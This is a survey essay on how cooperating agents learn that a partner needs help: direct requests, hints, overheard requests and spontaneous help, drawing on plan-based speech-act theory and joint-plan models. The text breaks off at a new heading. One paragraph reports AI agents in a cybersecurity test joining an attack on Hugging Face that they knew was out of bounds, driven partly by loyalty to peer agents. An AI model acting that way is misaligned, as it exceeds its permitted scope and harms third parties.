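# Requested, hinted and unprompted help among cooperating agents

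## What help is, and how one agent learns that another needs it

Help among cooperating agents is work that one team member does towards another's part of a joint task. Developmental psychologists study it in children and apes, conversation analysts in filmed gatherings and recorded phone calls, and computer scientists in robots and teams of programs. An agent can learn that a partner needs help from an outright request, from a hint, or by inferring it from the facts without being addressed. An agent that is asked learns both the need and a remedy from the request, while one that volunteers has to work out both and may misjudge the partner's plans and fetch the wrong thing.

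### Agents, goals and plans

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an ape, a robot or a piece of software. "Goal" has its ordinary meaning here, and *Helping Others in Interaction* (Salice and Satne, 2020) uses the Oxford dictionary's definition, "an aim or desired result". A subgoal is a smaller goal that an agent pursues as a step towards a larger one, such as making the sauce for a lasagna.

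In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) defined "plan" more exactly, in a formal model intended as a specification for designers of computer agents. Their main example is two people, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Each dish has a recipe, which in the model means any set of smaller actions that, under the right conditions, amount to doing a larger one. Roughly, an agent has a plan when it believes that a recipe will work and that it can carry out the steps, and intends to do so. Plans are usually partial. Kate, for example, may have decided on mushroom puffs without yet knowing how to make them. An obstacle (anything that blocks a step, such as a missing fact, tool or ability) can also make a complete plan partial again.

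To cooperate, Kate and Dan must agree on at least part of a recipe for the whole dinner and on who plans each dish. They also need an attitude that a solitary cook does not. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and she intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. An ordinary intention commits an agent to acting, while an intention-that commits it to something coming true, such as a partner's success. Kate's intention-that keeps her from taking the only lasagna pan and gives her a reason to help Dan, but it does not lead her to plan how to boil the noodles.

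Kate only has to believe that Dan has a recipe and can follow it. She does not need to know the recipe itself, because telling everybody every detail would take an enormous amount of communication. But Grosz and Kraus point out that if Kate does not know Dan's lasagna calls for mushrooms, she may plan to use all of them in her puffs and never see the conflict. For the same reason, she may not realize that Dan needs anything.

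### What counts as help

In Salice and Satne's working definition, one agent helps another when it contributes to the other's goal and predicts that the other will benefit. This is too broad on its own. Suppose Kate and Dan plan a dinner together, and the plan is for Kate to make the appetizer. Her appetizer contributes to a dinner Dan wants, and she knows he will enjoy it, but she is only doing her share. She would be helping Dan if she contributed to something the plan left to him.

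Salice and Satne give the example of two philosophers, Alba and Simon, who are writing a paper together. Simon cannot deliver his part, so Alba steps in. If she does so only because she wants the paper finished, Simon's benefit is a foreseen side effect, and Salice and Satne call the help indirect. If she also intends to further Simon's goal, they call it direct. Even direct help need not be altruistic, since Alba might intend to further Simon's goal because she worries about her reputation in the department.

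Exchange differs from collaboration because the parties need not share a goal. If Dan hires Tony to make the noodles, Tony has agreed to produce them but need not care whether the lasagna or the dinner succeeds. Collaborators all have a stake in the whole and in each other's parts, and Grosz and Kraus use this difference to separate collaborating from contracting out. They also allow for help within a contract, as when Dan offers to pick up Tony's ingredients.

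A stricter definition comes from logic. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, writes Eᵢφ for "agent i brings it about that φ" and Aⱼφ for "agent j tries to bring it about that φ". Agent i then successfully assists j to achieve φ when

Eᵢ(Aⱼφ → φ) ∧ Aⱼφ

In words, i brings it about that φ comes true if j tries, and j does try. In this logic, whatever an agent brings about is the case, so φ follows. φ can come true this way even though neither agent brought it about alone, which is a natural way to describe a lasagna Dan made with eggs from Kate.

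Under the formula, Kate has not assisted Dan if he gives up and she makes the lasagna herself, because he did not try. She has also not assisted him if she drops the eggs on the way home and no lasagna results. The looser definition is more useful for studying how help goes wrong, because it includes failed attempts, which also need explaining.

In psychology, Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, treats helping as only one of three kinds of kind act, which differ in the problem they respond to. Helping responds to an instrumental need, which means someone has difficulty finishing what they are trying to do. Sharing responds to the lack of some resource, and comforting responds to distress. Help with a partner's subgoal is helping in Dunfield's sense.

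Every kind of help takes the helper's time and resources. It also interrupts work, and it may require the two agents to exchange messages and the partner to replan afterwards.

### Four ways to get eggs

In a variation of the dinner example, Dan is making his noodles from scratch and needs eggs, but there are none. Kate is about to go out on an errand that takes her past a shop.

In one version Dan asks Kate to bring back some eggs. This is a direct request, which openly asks a particular agent to do something. In another he says "we're out of eggs". This is an indirect request, because he states a fact but means Kate to recognise that he is asking for help. If she buys the eggs in either case, she gives requested help.

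In a third version, Dan phones a friend, Jon, to ask for eggs, and Kate overhears. In the last, nobody says anything, and Kate sees the empty box on her way out. If she buys eggs in either version, her help is unprompted, because nobody addressed a request to her. It is help on an overheard request in the third version and spontaneous help in the last, where she noticed a need that nobody had voiced.

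| Case | Who starts | What Kate must infer | Her evidence | Who can refuse | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Dan | Little: how many eggs, by when | Words addressed to her | Kate | Dan asks for the wrong thing |
| Indirect request | Dan | That the remark is a request, and for what | Words addressed to her, and the dinner plan | Kate, without openly saying no | A missed hint |
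| Overheard request | Kate | That Jon will not see to it | Words meant for Jon | Dan, if Kate offers first | Two people buy eggs |
| Spontaneous help | Kate | That Dan needs eggs and has made no arrangement | The empty box, and what she knows of his plan | Dan, if Kate offers first | Help that Dan did not want |

Real encounters vary more finely than the division into requested, hinted and unprompted help. *Recruitment* (Kendrick and Drew, 2016) draws on about 300 filmed cases among friends, family and colleagues, and arranges the ways of getting assistance from most to least explicit. At one end, Graham, who has just rolled a cigarette, asks Daniel to pass him some matches. In between, Kerry complains about having to eat in front of the researchers' camera, and her housemate offers to turn it off. Travis, signing a form on his knee, says "oh god". Mark tilts his head at a picture that is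 upside down from where he sits, and Rachael holds the book up for him. At the other end, Becky gets up to answer her phone, and Shannon starts sliding her chair out of the way before Becky shows any difficulty getting past.

Kendrick and Drew place the main break in this scale directly after the explicit request. A request puts the other person under an obligation and specifies the remedy. Everything further along the scale only creates an opportunity to help, and the helper has to work out the remedy.

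"We're out of eggs" could be either a request or a complaint. If Dan means it as a request, Kate lets him down by ignoring it. If he is just grumbling and she buys eggs, she has volunteered. Even someone watching a film of the scene might not be able to tell which he meant. Gestures can be ambiguous too. At one party in the collection, Dustin twirled the ice in his nearly empty glass, apparently to settle the last of the drink before a final sip. Tyler looked up from his phone, took the glass and went to refill it. To work out what Dan means, Kate can use plan recognition, which is inferring what an agent is trying to do, and how, from what it does or says.

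The scale ranks needs by how openly the person in need shows them, so it has no separate place for an overheard request. Dan's call to Jon is explicit, so Kate, who overhears it, knows exactly what Dan needs but not whether someone else is already dealing with it.

### Where offers belong

An offer is a proposal to help that the other agent can decline before any help is given. It falls between requested and unprompted help because the helper initiates it, as in unprompted help, but the other agent still has a say. Linguists have had trouble classifying offers for a similar reason. *The classification of cooperative illocutionary acts* (Hancher, 1979) places offering among the speech acts in which the speaker both commits to something and tries to direct the hearer.

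Grosz and Kraus's cooks show the difference between offering help and just helping. Dan might offer to pick up the ingredients for Kate's mushroom puffs. He might also, while chopping onions for his own sauce, chop one more for her without saying anything. The extra onion takes him almost no effort, and little is lost if she doesn't need it. A wrong guess about the shopping would waste more, and asking first can save him the trip. In Kendrick and Drew's film of Travis, the question let him decline help. Kevin heard the "oh god" and held out a stack of papers to lean on, asking "you want that". Travis answered "no", paused, and said "I'll cope".

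Offers can be socially awkward, though. Kendrick and Drew (2014), in *The putative preference for offers over requests*, examined 97 offers and requests from phone calls and found that requests were most frequent near the start and offers towards the end. This contradicts the claim that callers put off their requests until late in a conversation, which had been used to support a common view among conversation analysts, that people would rather receive an offer than have to ask. Callers who rang specially to make an offer explained themselves at some length first. Kendrick and Drew suggest they did this because an offer implies that the recipient needs help and can put them in the caller's debt.

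A partner can offer help only if it can anticipate the need. In one call Gordon asks his mother to bring him a particular letter, which she could hardly have guessed he wanted. In another he asks a friend, Norm, for a lift to an event that both are attending, which Norm might have offered before being asked. Many offers come just after the other person has described a problem, which works much like a hint. When Emma says she does not know what to do about getting Barbara to the bus depot, for example, Lottie offers to drive her.

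### Noticing, deciding and being welcome

Unrequested help can fail at three points. The helper may not notice the need, may notice it but decide not to act, or may give help that turns out to be unwelcome or harmful.

Dunfield says a helper must recognise that another person has a problem, find its cause, and be motivated to do something about it. The cause matters because similar signs can call for opposite remedies. Someone who is upset because they are hungry needs food, while someone too upset to eat needs company first. In the kitchen, an empty egg box could mean that Dan is stuck, or that he has just cracked the last egg into the dough and needs no more.

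The clearest current evidence that noticing a need and deciding to help are different abilities comes from tests of AI models. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed models in small teams that needed something that was nobody's job and that nobody asked the model to do. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so its failures were unlikely to come from inability. In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Across the 19 models in the main test, only 12% of 872 failures came after the model had noticed the need. That figure is a lower bound because it is based on what the models wrote to their teammates, and a model can notice a problem without mentioning it.

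In one task, a supplier emails a university purchasing team that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an approved order of £18,640 planned for that day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the email, looked through the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the same email four times and protected its own orders, but never opened the queue. In a hospital scheduling task, however, Opus caught a colleague's mistake, while Astra never looked. A general unwillingness to help is therefore unlikely to explain either model's failure.

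Help that produces a good outcome may still be unwelcome. The purchasing task counts an order placed in time as a success, but the colleague on leave never gets to say whether they minded. Help can also please the partner but hurt somebody else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that it was out of bounds. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by the independent evaluator METR that "a general inclination to help their 'peers'" partly drove the agents.

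No single method covers all three points. Theories of requests and joint plans can show when help follows from commitments the agents already have, but not how often real agents keep those commitments. Simulated software teams allow exact comparisons of effort, but the programmer chooses how much effort each action takes. Experiments with children, apes and adults can keep the need the same and vary whether anyone voices it, so they are good for studying whether helpers notice a need and are willing to act on it, though usually the favour is small. Studies of machines that help people are the best source on whether help is welcome, because people can be annoyed and say so. Tests of AI agents record what each agent read and wrote, so a researcher can often tell an agent that missed the need from one that saw it and did nothing, but the results become outdated quickly as new models replace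 the ones tested.

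## Requests and hints: how a hearer works out what is wanted

When Dan says "we're out of eggs", Kate infers that he wants her to buy some by working out why he said it. Between 1978 and 1980, the computer scientists Philip Cohen, James Allen and Raymond Perrault developed a theory of how hearers do this, starting from the philosophical idea that saying something is a way of doing something. In their theory, a remark is a step in the speaker's plan, and the hearer understands it by reconstructing that plan.

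### Speech acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in 1962 that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is entering into a marriage, not reporting on one. He then argued that every utterance is an action, or speech act. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) summarises the three things Austin thought a speaker does. The speaker utters meaningful words (the locutionary act). In uttering them, the speaker asks, warns, promises or the like (the illocutionary act). By uttering them, the speaker may also have a further effect, such as frightening the hearer with a warning (the perlocutionary act). Speakers do not control these further effects, so Dan can ask for eggs properly and still get none.

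John Searle, another philosopher, listed conditions for performing each kind of speech act successfully. Leaving aside routine ones, such as that Kate can hear, Dan requests something of her when:

- what he says concerns a future action of hers;
- she is able to do it, he believes she is, and it is not obvious to both that she would do it anyway;
- he wants her to do it;
- his utterance is an attempt to get her to do it;
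- he wants her to realise that he intends her to do it.

The condition about what Kate realises goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), retell Grice's example of a man who throws a coin out of the window so that a greedy visitor will run out after it. The man has not told the visitor to leave, because the visitor need not realise that the man wanted him to go. Similarly, if Dan leaves the empty egg box where Kate will see it and hopes she will think he forgot to throw it away, he has not asked her for eggs, even if he gets them.

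### A request as a step in a plan

By the 1970s, computer scientists had programs that planned by chaining actions together. These programs described each action by its preconditions (what must hold before the action can happen), its effects, and sometimes its body (the means by which the effects come about). Cohen and Perrault described speech acts in the same way, so that a program could use the same method to plan moving a box and asking for help with it.

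In their example, the program and John are in a room, and the program's goal is for John to be outside. John can walk out only if he is in the room and wants to leave. If the program believes he does not want to leave yet, it needs a way to make him want to, such as a request. If it believes he is about to leave anyway, asking would achieve nothing, so it plans no request. Searle's condition that it must not be obvious that the hearer will do the action anyway therefore needs no special rule, because it follows from sensible planning.

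A request cannot change what John wants directly. It can only change what he believes, and then he has to decide. Perrault and Allen built this into their definition of a request:

- Precondition: the speaker wants the hearer to do the action.
- Body: the hearer believes that the speaker wants this.
- Effect: the hearer wants to do the action.

The definition does not require any particular wording. "Pass the salt" is a standard way to produce the belief specified in the definition's body, but any other remark, including a hint, satisfies the definition if it produces that belief in the right way.

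A speaker can also use planning to decide what to add to a request. *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) describes a program called OSCAR that planned requests to its user. When OSCAR was outside a closed door and believed that the user inside did not know where the key was, it could plan "Please open the door. The key is in the closet". If the user did not know where the key was, the request alone would fail for a reason that OSCAR could have foreseen.

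### From "Can you pass the salt?" to a request

Suppose Dan asks Kate at dinner, "Can you pass the salt?" In form this is a question about her abilities. Perrault and Allen work through a close relative, "Do you have the salt?", in full, and say that "Can you pass the salt?" goes the same way. Kate's reasoning would run like this:

| Step | What Kate infers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dan has asked whether she can pass the salt | None: the form of the sentence shows it |
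| 2 | He wants her to tell him whether she can | Action–effect |
| 3 | He wants to know whether she can | Action–effect |
| 4 | He wants her to be able to | Know-positive |
| 5 | He wants her to pass it | Precondition–action |
| 6 | He is requesting that she pass it | Body–action |

The action–effect rule is that someone who wants an action done plausibly wants its effects. If Dan wants Kate to tell him whether she can pass the salt, he plausibly wants to know whether she can, because he will know once she tells him. Under the know-positive rule, someone who wants to know whether a thing is true plausibly wants it to be true. Under the precondition–action rule, someone who wants the preconditions of an action to hold plausibly wants the action. Under the body–action rule, someone who wants to bring about the body of an action plausibly wants to do the action.

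From step 2 to step 5, Kate infers more than Dan's wishes. She infers that he wants her to recognise them. With B for "believes" and W for "wants", her conclusion at step 5 is

B(Kate, W(Dan, B(Kate, W(Dan, Kate passes the salt))))

In words, Kate believes that Dan wants her to believe that he wants her to pass the salt. The inner belief, that he wants her to pass it, is the body of a request, so step 6 follows. Perrault and Allen justify this nesting of beliefs and wants by assuming people know that others make and recognise plans as they do, and so can count on each other to draw these inferences.

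None of the rules is logically valid. Someone who wants to know whether something is true may want it to be false, or may simply want to know. A parent leaving a child at a station might ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes. Perrault and Allen therefore rate competing interpretations by rules of thumb. One rule of thumb counts against any plan containing an action whose effects already hold. Dan and Kate both know that she can pass the salt, so he would gain nothing from an answer, and she has to look beyond step 3. Another counts against plans containing an action the agent cannot perform. A third favours the interpretation that the speaker meant the hearer to reach, unless several incompatible ones are equally open, because the speaker could not then have relied on the hearer to pick the right one.

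How a hearer interprets a question also depends on what they expect the speaker to want. If an interviewer tells a room of job applicants that she wants to know how many can write a sorting program, and then asks each of them "Can you write a sort/merge?", they should answer the question rather than start writing the program.

An earlier proposal by the linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff only listed which literal forms convey which requests, whereas the plan-based rules also explain why some forms work and others do not. "Is the salt near you?" can be a request because Kate must be near the salt to reach it and must have it to pass it. "Do I want the salt?" cannot be one, because people do not find out their own wishes by asking others. Rules about requests are not enough to interpret "we're out of eggs". Kate also needs to know that Dan's noodles take eggs and that her errand goes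 past a shop.

### Answering the plan instead of the question

Once a hearer has reconstructed a speaker's plan, she can check it for obstacles that the speaker cannot easily overcome without help. *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (Allen and Perrault, 1979) gives the example of a customer who asks a shop assistant "Where are the steaks?" and gets the reply "How many do you want?" The assistant has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them. The assistant might do this even if he knew that the customer meant to get them himself.

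In another example, from Perrault and colleagues, someone asks "Where's the nearest service station?" and is told "It's closed". The reply gives no location, but it makes sense if the questioner wants to use the station. "Two blocks east" would answer the question but mislead the questioner into making a wasted trip.

Allen wrote a program that acted as an information clerk at a railway station and detected obstacles like this. It assumed that passengers wanted either to board a train or to meet one. From the words "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" alone, it could infer that the passenger wanted to board, because only departing trains had a destination other than Toronto. The passenger evidently knew the time but probably not the platform gate, so the program answered with something like "Gate 8", although the passenger hadn't asked for the gate. The program had only two goals to choose between,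 so its task was easier than Kate's in a kitchen, where the same remark could belong to many plans.

A passenger asks a clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", and the clerk replies, "Yes, at 3:15". The passenger may have wanted only a yes or no, in which case the clerk added the time to be helpful. Or the passenger may have expected the clerk to infer that he wanted the time, in which case he was asking for it indirectly. The clerk makes the same inferences and gives the same answer whether or not the passenger intended those inferences.

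Allen and Perrault point out that a clerk who cannot give the time can simply say no if the passenger asked only whether he knew it, but should explain why he can't give it if the passenger was asking for the time. The same distinction applies to "It's cold here". If the speaker was only commenting on the temperature, a helpful hearer may still close the window, but she lets nobody down by leaving it open.

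### Acting to be helpful, or because the speaker meant it

In *Signalling the Interpretation of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Cohen looked for a way to tell from a conversation which of the two had happened. In Cohen's example, an expert is teaching a novice by teletype to put together a toy water pump. The expert writes, "We need a clear bent tube for the bottom hole." The novice fits the tube and writes back, "OK, it's done." The expert then tells her to start pumping.

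On the "helpful" path, the novice takes the expert's sentence as a plain statement about something they both need. Because she is helpful, she works out the plan behind it and fits the tube to further that plan. She acts on her own judgement and on her private beliefs about what the expert thinks and wants. On the "intended" path, she infers that the expert intended them to believe mutually that he intended her to fit the tube. She fits it because she thinks he meant her to, and she could later describe what he wrote as a request.

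Two people mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, each believes that the other believes that they believe it, and so on without end. Perrault and Allen cite the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who gave counterexamples to show that no finite number of these layers is enough to define communication. Dan's planted egg box shows why one or two layers are not enough. Kate might see through the trick and know that Dan wants eggs, but as long as he thinks he has fooled her, they do not mutually believe that he asked. A program can store the endless series as a loop, and two people establish it at once when one says something plainly to the other face to face.

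Cohen's evidence for the intended path is the word "it" in the novice's reply. "It" refers to fitting the tube, but the expert had mentioned only a tube and a hole. Linguists had proposed that a speaker can use a pronoun only for what both parties mutually believe to be at the centre of attention. If the novice had only guessed privately that the tube should go on, she would have had no reason to think that the expert had this action in mind for her, and "it" would have had nothing to refer to. If they mutually believed that he intended her to fit the tube, that action was already at the centre of attention. The reply "I've put the bent tube on" would not have been evidence of this, because she might write that simply to keep him informed.

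The intended path is also the likelier one under Perrault and Allen's rules of thumb, because both parties know that the tube goes on next, and in a lesson both expect the expert to want the novice to do each step. Cohen made the example up, but reported similar exchanges in experiments by telephone and teletype. The argument also assumes that inferring a mutually believed goal is what brings it into focus. The novice's "it" is evidence only of how she took the sentence. The expert's reply, "OK, now, start pumping", shows that he thinks she took it correctly.

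Without such signals, Kate and Dan may disagree about whether she volunteered to buy the eggs. If he was hinting and she thinks she volunteered, she may expect more thanks than he thinks he owes. If he was only grumbling and she took it as a request, she may resent an errand he never asked her to run.

### Convention or inference

People understand such a request instantly, and Morgan (1978), in *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts*, argued that they do not need six steps of reasoning to do so. Morgan separated conventions of language, which give a sentence its literal meaning, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use sentences for. "Can you pass the salt?" literally asks about ability, but by a convention of usage English speakers use it to ask for salt.

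Differences between near-synonyms support Morgan's view. "Can you reach the salt?" normally conveys a request, while "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally does not, though both ask the same thing. Perrault and Allen admit that their rules derive a request from both, and they see no obvious way to fix this without making their ratings depend on the wording. Hinkelman and Allen, in *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity* (1989), add that the Hebrew equivalent of "You want to cook dinner" can be a request, while the English sentence is not one in Britain. They also cite an experimental finding that people, in context, reach the idiomatic meaning of such sentences faster than the literal one. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that hearers always start from the literal question.

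Perrault and Allen reply that they were explaining why a remark can count as a request, not how quickly a brain or an efficient program recognizes it as one. They expect a practical system to skip many of the steps, but the full chain would still be needed to check that the shortcuts reach the right conclusion.

People's answers also suggest that hearers still take in the literal question. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, reports that when a researcher asked 61 students in Los Angeles whether they could tell him the time, 31 replied in two parts, as in "Yes, I can – it's six". The reverse order, "It's six – yes, I can", would be very odd. Clark proposes that a speaker may mean the literal question seriously or only as a formality, and that listeners use several sources of information to judge which. Five experiments, in which callers telephoned 950 local merchants with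 ordinary questions, supported this view.

Hinkelman and Allen's design combines convention with inference. Rules about wording first propose a few interpretations, and reasoning about plans then removes those that do not fit the situation. For example, "Can you speak Spanish?" could be a question or a request. Plan reasoning rules out the question if the speaker knows that the hearer speaks Spanish, and the request if she knows that the hearer does not. Adding "please" leaves only the request, whatever she knows. The program reasons further only if no plausible interpretation remains, or if it cannot plan a reply without settling the meaning. When they published, Hinkelman and Allen had built the rules about wording and the plausibility check, but not the further reasoning.

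The cases that matter most for unprompted help depend on inference rather than convention. "Got a light?" is a stock phrase, but "Got a donut?" sounds odd as a request. No convention connects "Did the dryer stop?" with unloading the dryer, or "we're out of eggs" with a trip to the shop, so the hearer has to know what the speaker is trying to get done.

### Hidden plans and unwilling hearers

In *Intention, Information, and Structure in Discourse*, Hobbs agrees that, broadly, people understand remarks by their purpose, but he objects to the plan-based approach because hearers cannot see speakers' plans. A speaker's plan causes him to speak, but only the hearer's belief about that plan can affect how she understands him, so the theory must explain where she gets that belief.

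Hobbs proposes that a hearer looks for the best explanation of what she hears, filling gaps with assumptions. One example comes from recorded exchanges between an expert and an apprentice repairing an air compressor from different rooms. When told to tighten a bolt with a ratchet wrench, the apprentice asked, "What's a ratchet wrench?" The expert answered that it was between the wheel puller and the box wrenches. He had worked out that she wanted to use the wrench, would have to find it first, and was asking what it was in order to find it. In Hobbs's formal version, the uncertain steps include explicit assumptions, which could turn out to be false. If the apprentice had been looking at a row of unlabelled tools, she might have needed a description instead.

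The objection therefore limits how confident a hearer should be, but it does not defeat the theory. Kate's reading of Dan's plan is a hypothesis, and she has less evidence for it when he says little.

Another weakness of the early theory is that it assumes the hearer's goodwill. In Cohen and Perrault's account, a request makes the hearer want to act because the hearer learns what the speaker wants and then wants it too. They acknowledged that this was trivially simple. Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994), object that it cannot explain why people answer a stranger who asks "Do you have the time?" A commitment to a partner's success cannot explain it either, because the two have no joint plan. Goodwill also doesn't explain why a politician still responds when a journalist asks about something the politician wants to keep secret.

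Traum and Allen propose that requests and questions create obligations. Somebody who receives a request need not comply, but must tell the speaker whether he accepts or rejects it. They built this rule into a program that helped a user plan rail freight, and had the program deal with its outstanding obligations before pursuing its own goals. Even a refusal therefore helps the speaker, who learns that he must look elsewhere.

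### Why people hint, and what happens when a hint fails

Clark, drawing on work by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson among others, suggests that people make requests indirectly mainly to be polite, even when asking outright would get an answer. A speaker who says "Loan me $100" presumes the standing to give orders. "Can you loan me $100?" lets the hearer decline by saying that they don't have the money. The speaker can also soften the imposition by asking permission to ask, as in "May I ask you to loan me $100?" But indirect wording is not enough to make a request polite. "I want you to loan me $100" is indirect by the plan-based definition because it states a wish, but it gives the hearer no grounds for declining and can be used to flaunt authority.

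A hint such as "we're out of eggs" leaves Kate even freer not to help, because she can say "oh, so we are" and go out without having refused anything. If she seems annoyed, Dan can say that he was only mentioning it. He couldn't plausibly say this after an outright request, because both would know, and know that the other knew, that he had asked. After a vague hint, each may suspect the truth without that shared knowledge. Deniability matters more when a request is risky, such as asking a colleague to cover up a mistake.

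Deniable hints are hard to reconcile with the plan-based theory, in which a speaker makes an indirect request only if he thinks the hearer is likely to recognise it. A hint that is easier to deny is also easier to miss. Dan can make his hint clearer by adding "and I need them for the noodles", but then he can hardly claim that he wanted nothing.

Speakers may also hint because they know the problem but not the remedy. Someone who says "it's cold here" leaves the hearer free to shut the window, turn up the heating or fetch a sweater. Hinting helps when the hearer knows more about what is possible, as Kate does about her own route past the shops.

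When Kate misses a hint, she does not know she has missed it. Hinkelman and Allen observe that even very cooperative people fail to recognise many kinds of indirect request, and researchers have since tested AI models for the same failing. Dan may believe he has dealt with the eggs and not phone Jon. If Kate had refused, he would have looked for another source at once, but now he may discover the problem only when she comes home without any. Hinting spared him some awkwardness, but he may have to go without noodles that evening, and he may blame Kate for ignoring a request she did not recognise.

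A hearer who is unsure can ask. In one of Perrault and colleagues' examples, a passenger says "When is the Windsor train?", and the clerk cannot tell whether he means the train to Windsor or the one from it. The clerk asks "The train to Windsor?" and gives the time after the passenger says yes. Kate can similarly ask Dan, "Shall I get some?" She is then agreeing to his request if he was hinting, or making an offer if he was only grumbling.

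## Why a partner would help without being asked: theories of joint plans

When Kate sees the empty egg box and Dan has said nothing, something other than a remark must make her consider buying eggs. Designers of computer agents have tried two approaches. One is to make agents benevolent, so that they help whenever they can. The other is to derive help from a plan that agents have agreed to carry out together, since an agent that wants the whole plan to succeed has a reason to help its partners with their parts.

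### Benevolence or commitment

Early research on teams of programs often assumed benevolence. In 1985 the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth objected that agents may have conflicting goals, and studied how such agents could make deals. Jaime Sichman and colleagues later worked on a theory of dependence, in which an agent looks for partners whose actions it needs and who may need something from it in return. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish two strengths of dependence. Dan depends strongly on Kate if he cannot get eggs without her, and weakly if he could get them himself but would rather she did.

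Even among friends, Kate can't decide which favours to do from benevolence alone. She could buy Dan's eggs, but she could also do his tax return, and if she did everything useful she would never finish her own errand. Bargaining over each favour also takes time, and hardly anyone would negotiate over chopping one onion. A joint plan narrows the choice because it gives Kate a reason to help with the lasagna but not to do the tax return.

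The philosopher Michael Bratman identified three features of what he called shared cooperative activity: the partners respond to each other, they are committed to the activity, and they are committed to supporting each other in it. Salice and Satne apply his account to Alba and Simon, two philosophers writing a paper together. Each intends that they write it through plans that fit together, and intends this partly because the other does. All this is common knowledge between them. These conditions rule out a case in which Alba hypnotises or threatens Simon into writing it with her.

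Suppose Alba reads Simon's half of their paper and sees that a conclusion does not follow. She is busy, but she reworks the argument until it is valid. On Bratman's account, she would be irrational to leave the mistake, other things being equal, because it gets in the way of the paper she intends to write. But she has not promised Simon anything. If he loses interest in the paper, she may drop it too without being at fault, and she then no longer has that reason to help him.

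### Help owed to a group and help that needs a further motive

Salice and Satne argue that this kind of commitment requires only indirect help, in which Simon's benefit is a foreseen side effect. Such help is still intentional, just as a cook who knows that making mayonnaise will leave a mess makes the mess intentionally without intending it. To help directly, by aiming at Simon's goal as well, Alba needs a further motive, such as sympathy or a principle of helping people. They call this a two-factor explanation because it combines the shared intention with a separate reason to help.

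They contrast it with help that one member of a group owes another. In their example, Alba and Simon live in a small Alpine community that decides, at a meeting Alba missed, to build a bridge. She doesn't particularly want a bridge but has nothing against one. The community asks her to list the materials and Simon to find suppliers. When Simon gets stuck, Alba has a reason to help him because "we" intend to build the bridge and his difficulty is part of "our" difficulty. This is a one-factor explanation because the group's intention alone accounts for her reason to help, though she may also have selfish or generous motives.

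The two cases also differ in who can end the commitment. If Simon gives up on the bridge, Alba is not free to do the same, because the community still intends to build it and its members could blame her. Only the group can release her. Salice and Satne hold that this applies even to a group of two, although in practice one person's withdrawal often makes it clear that both have agreed to stop.

The argument assumes that a group can have an intention, or at least that its members can treat it as having one. It also assumes that whoever intends a whole intends its parts, which is open to doubt because the community could get its bridge by giving Simon's job to somebody else. Alba would then serve the group's intention by replacing Simon rather than helping him. To explain why she would help him with *his* part, a theory must include some commitment to Simon's doing it.

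### What a joint plan requires of each partner

Grosz and Kraus's SharedPlans model includes such a commitment. Kate and Dan must agree on at least part of a recipe, and each must also intend that they make the dinner together and that the other be able to do their own part.

Grosz and Kraus show why Kate needs an intention about Dan's lasagna as well as one about the dinner as a whole. Suppose she wants to make spinach squares, which need the only lasagna pan. If she intended only that they make dinner, she could take the pan, because Dan could make spaghetti instead. If she also intends that Dan be able to make lasagna, she has a reason to leave him the pan. She also has a reason to remove an obstacle to the lasagna, even when they could make dinner some other way.

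An intention-that does not commit Kate to planning Dan's part, but she can act on it in smaller ways. If his egg whites will not whip, she can talk the problem over with him. She can also leave the mixer free and not ask him to plant the vegetable garden at the same time.

In a later version of the model, presented in Grosz and Hunsberger's *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, these intentions come from obligations that the partners' group decisions create. When Kate and Dan decide that he will make the main course, he becomes obliged to intend to make it, and she becomes obliged to intend that he be able to. Neither may then change what they intend as a group without another group decision. Kate can buy eggs for Dan on her own initiative, but she cannot decide alone to move the dinner to her house. Grosz and Hunsberger argue that such obligations and restrictions capture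 much of what philosophers have wanted from collective intentions, without requiring a special kind of intention that only groups have.

Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes had proposed a stricter theory in *On acting together* (1990). As Grosz and Kraus describe it, partners with a joint commitment must keep it until they believe they have reached the goal, cannot reach it, or no longer have some agreed reason for pursuing it. An agent that privately discovers that the goal is met or out of reach takes on a new commitment to make this mutually known. If Kate learns that the power will be off all evening, she must tell Dan before she gives up on the dinner. The theory therefore requires partners to warn each other unprompted, but Grosz and Kraus point out that it does not explain in detail how other kinds of unprompted help arise.

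In SharedPlans the warning follows from the intentions-that. If Dan ruins the sauce and cannot finish the lasagna, he still intends that they make dinner. He considers telling Kate because that might rescue the dinner. If he has lost interest in the dinner, he has a reason to tell her only if he has some other intention concerning her, for example that she be willing to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus remark that some people explain themselves when they drop out and others do not, and that designers can build agents of either sort. If Dan does not explain himself, Kate may go on waiting for a lasagna he has abandoned. Grosz and Kraus cite experiments by Nick Jennings, who built a system for managing electricity transport on a version of the stricter theory. His results suggested that agents wasted less work when they told their teammates about tasks they could no longer carry out.

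### From an intention-that to a favour

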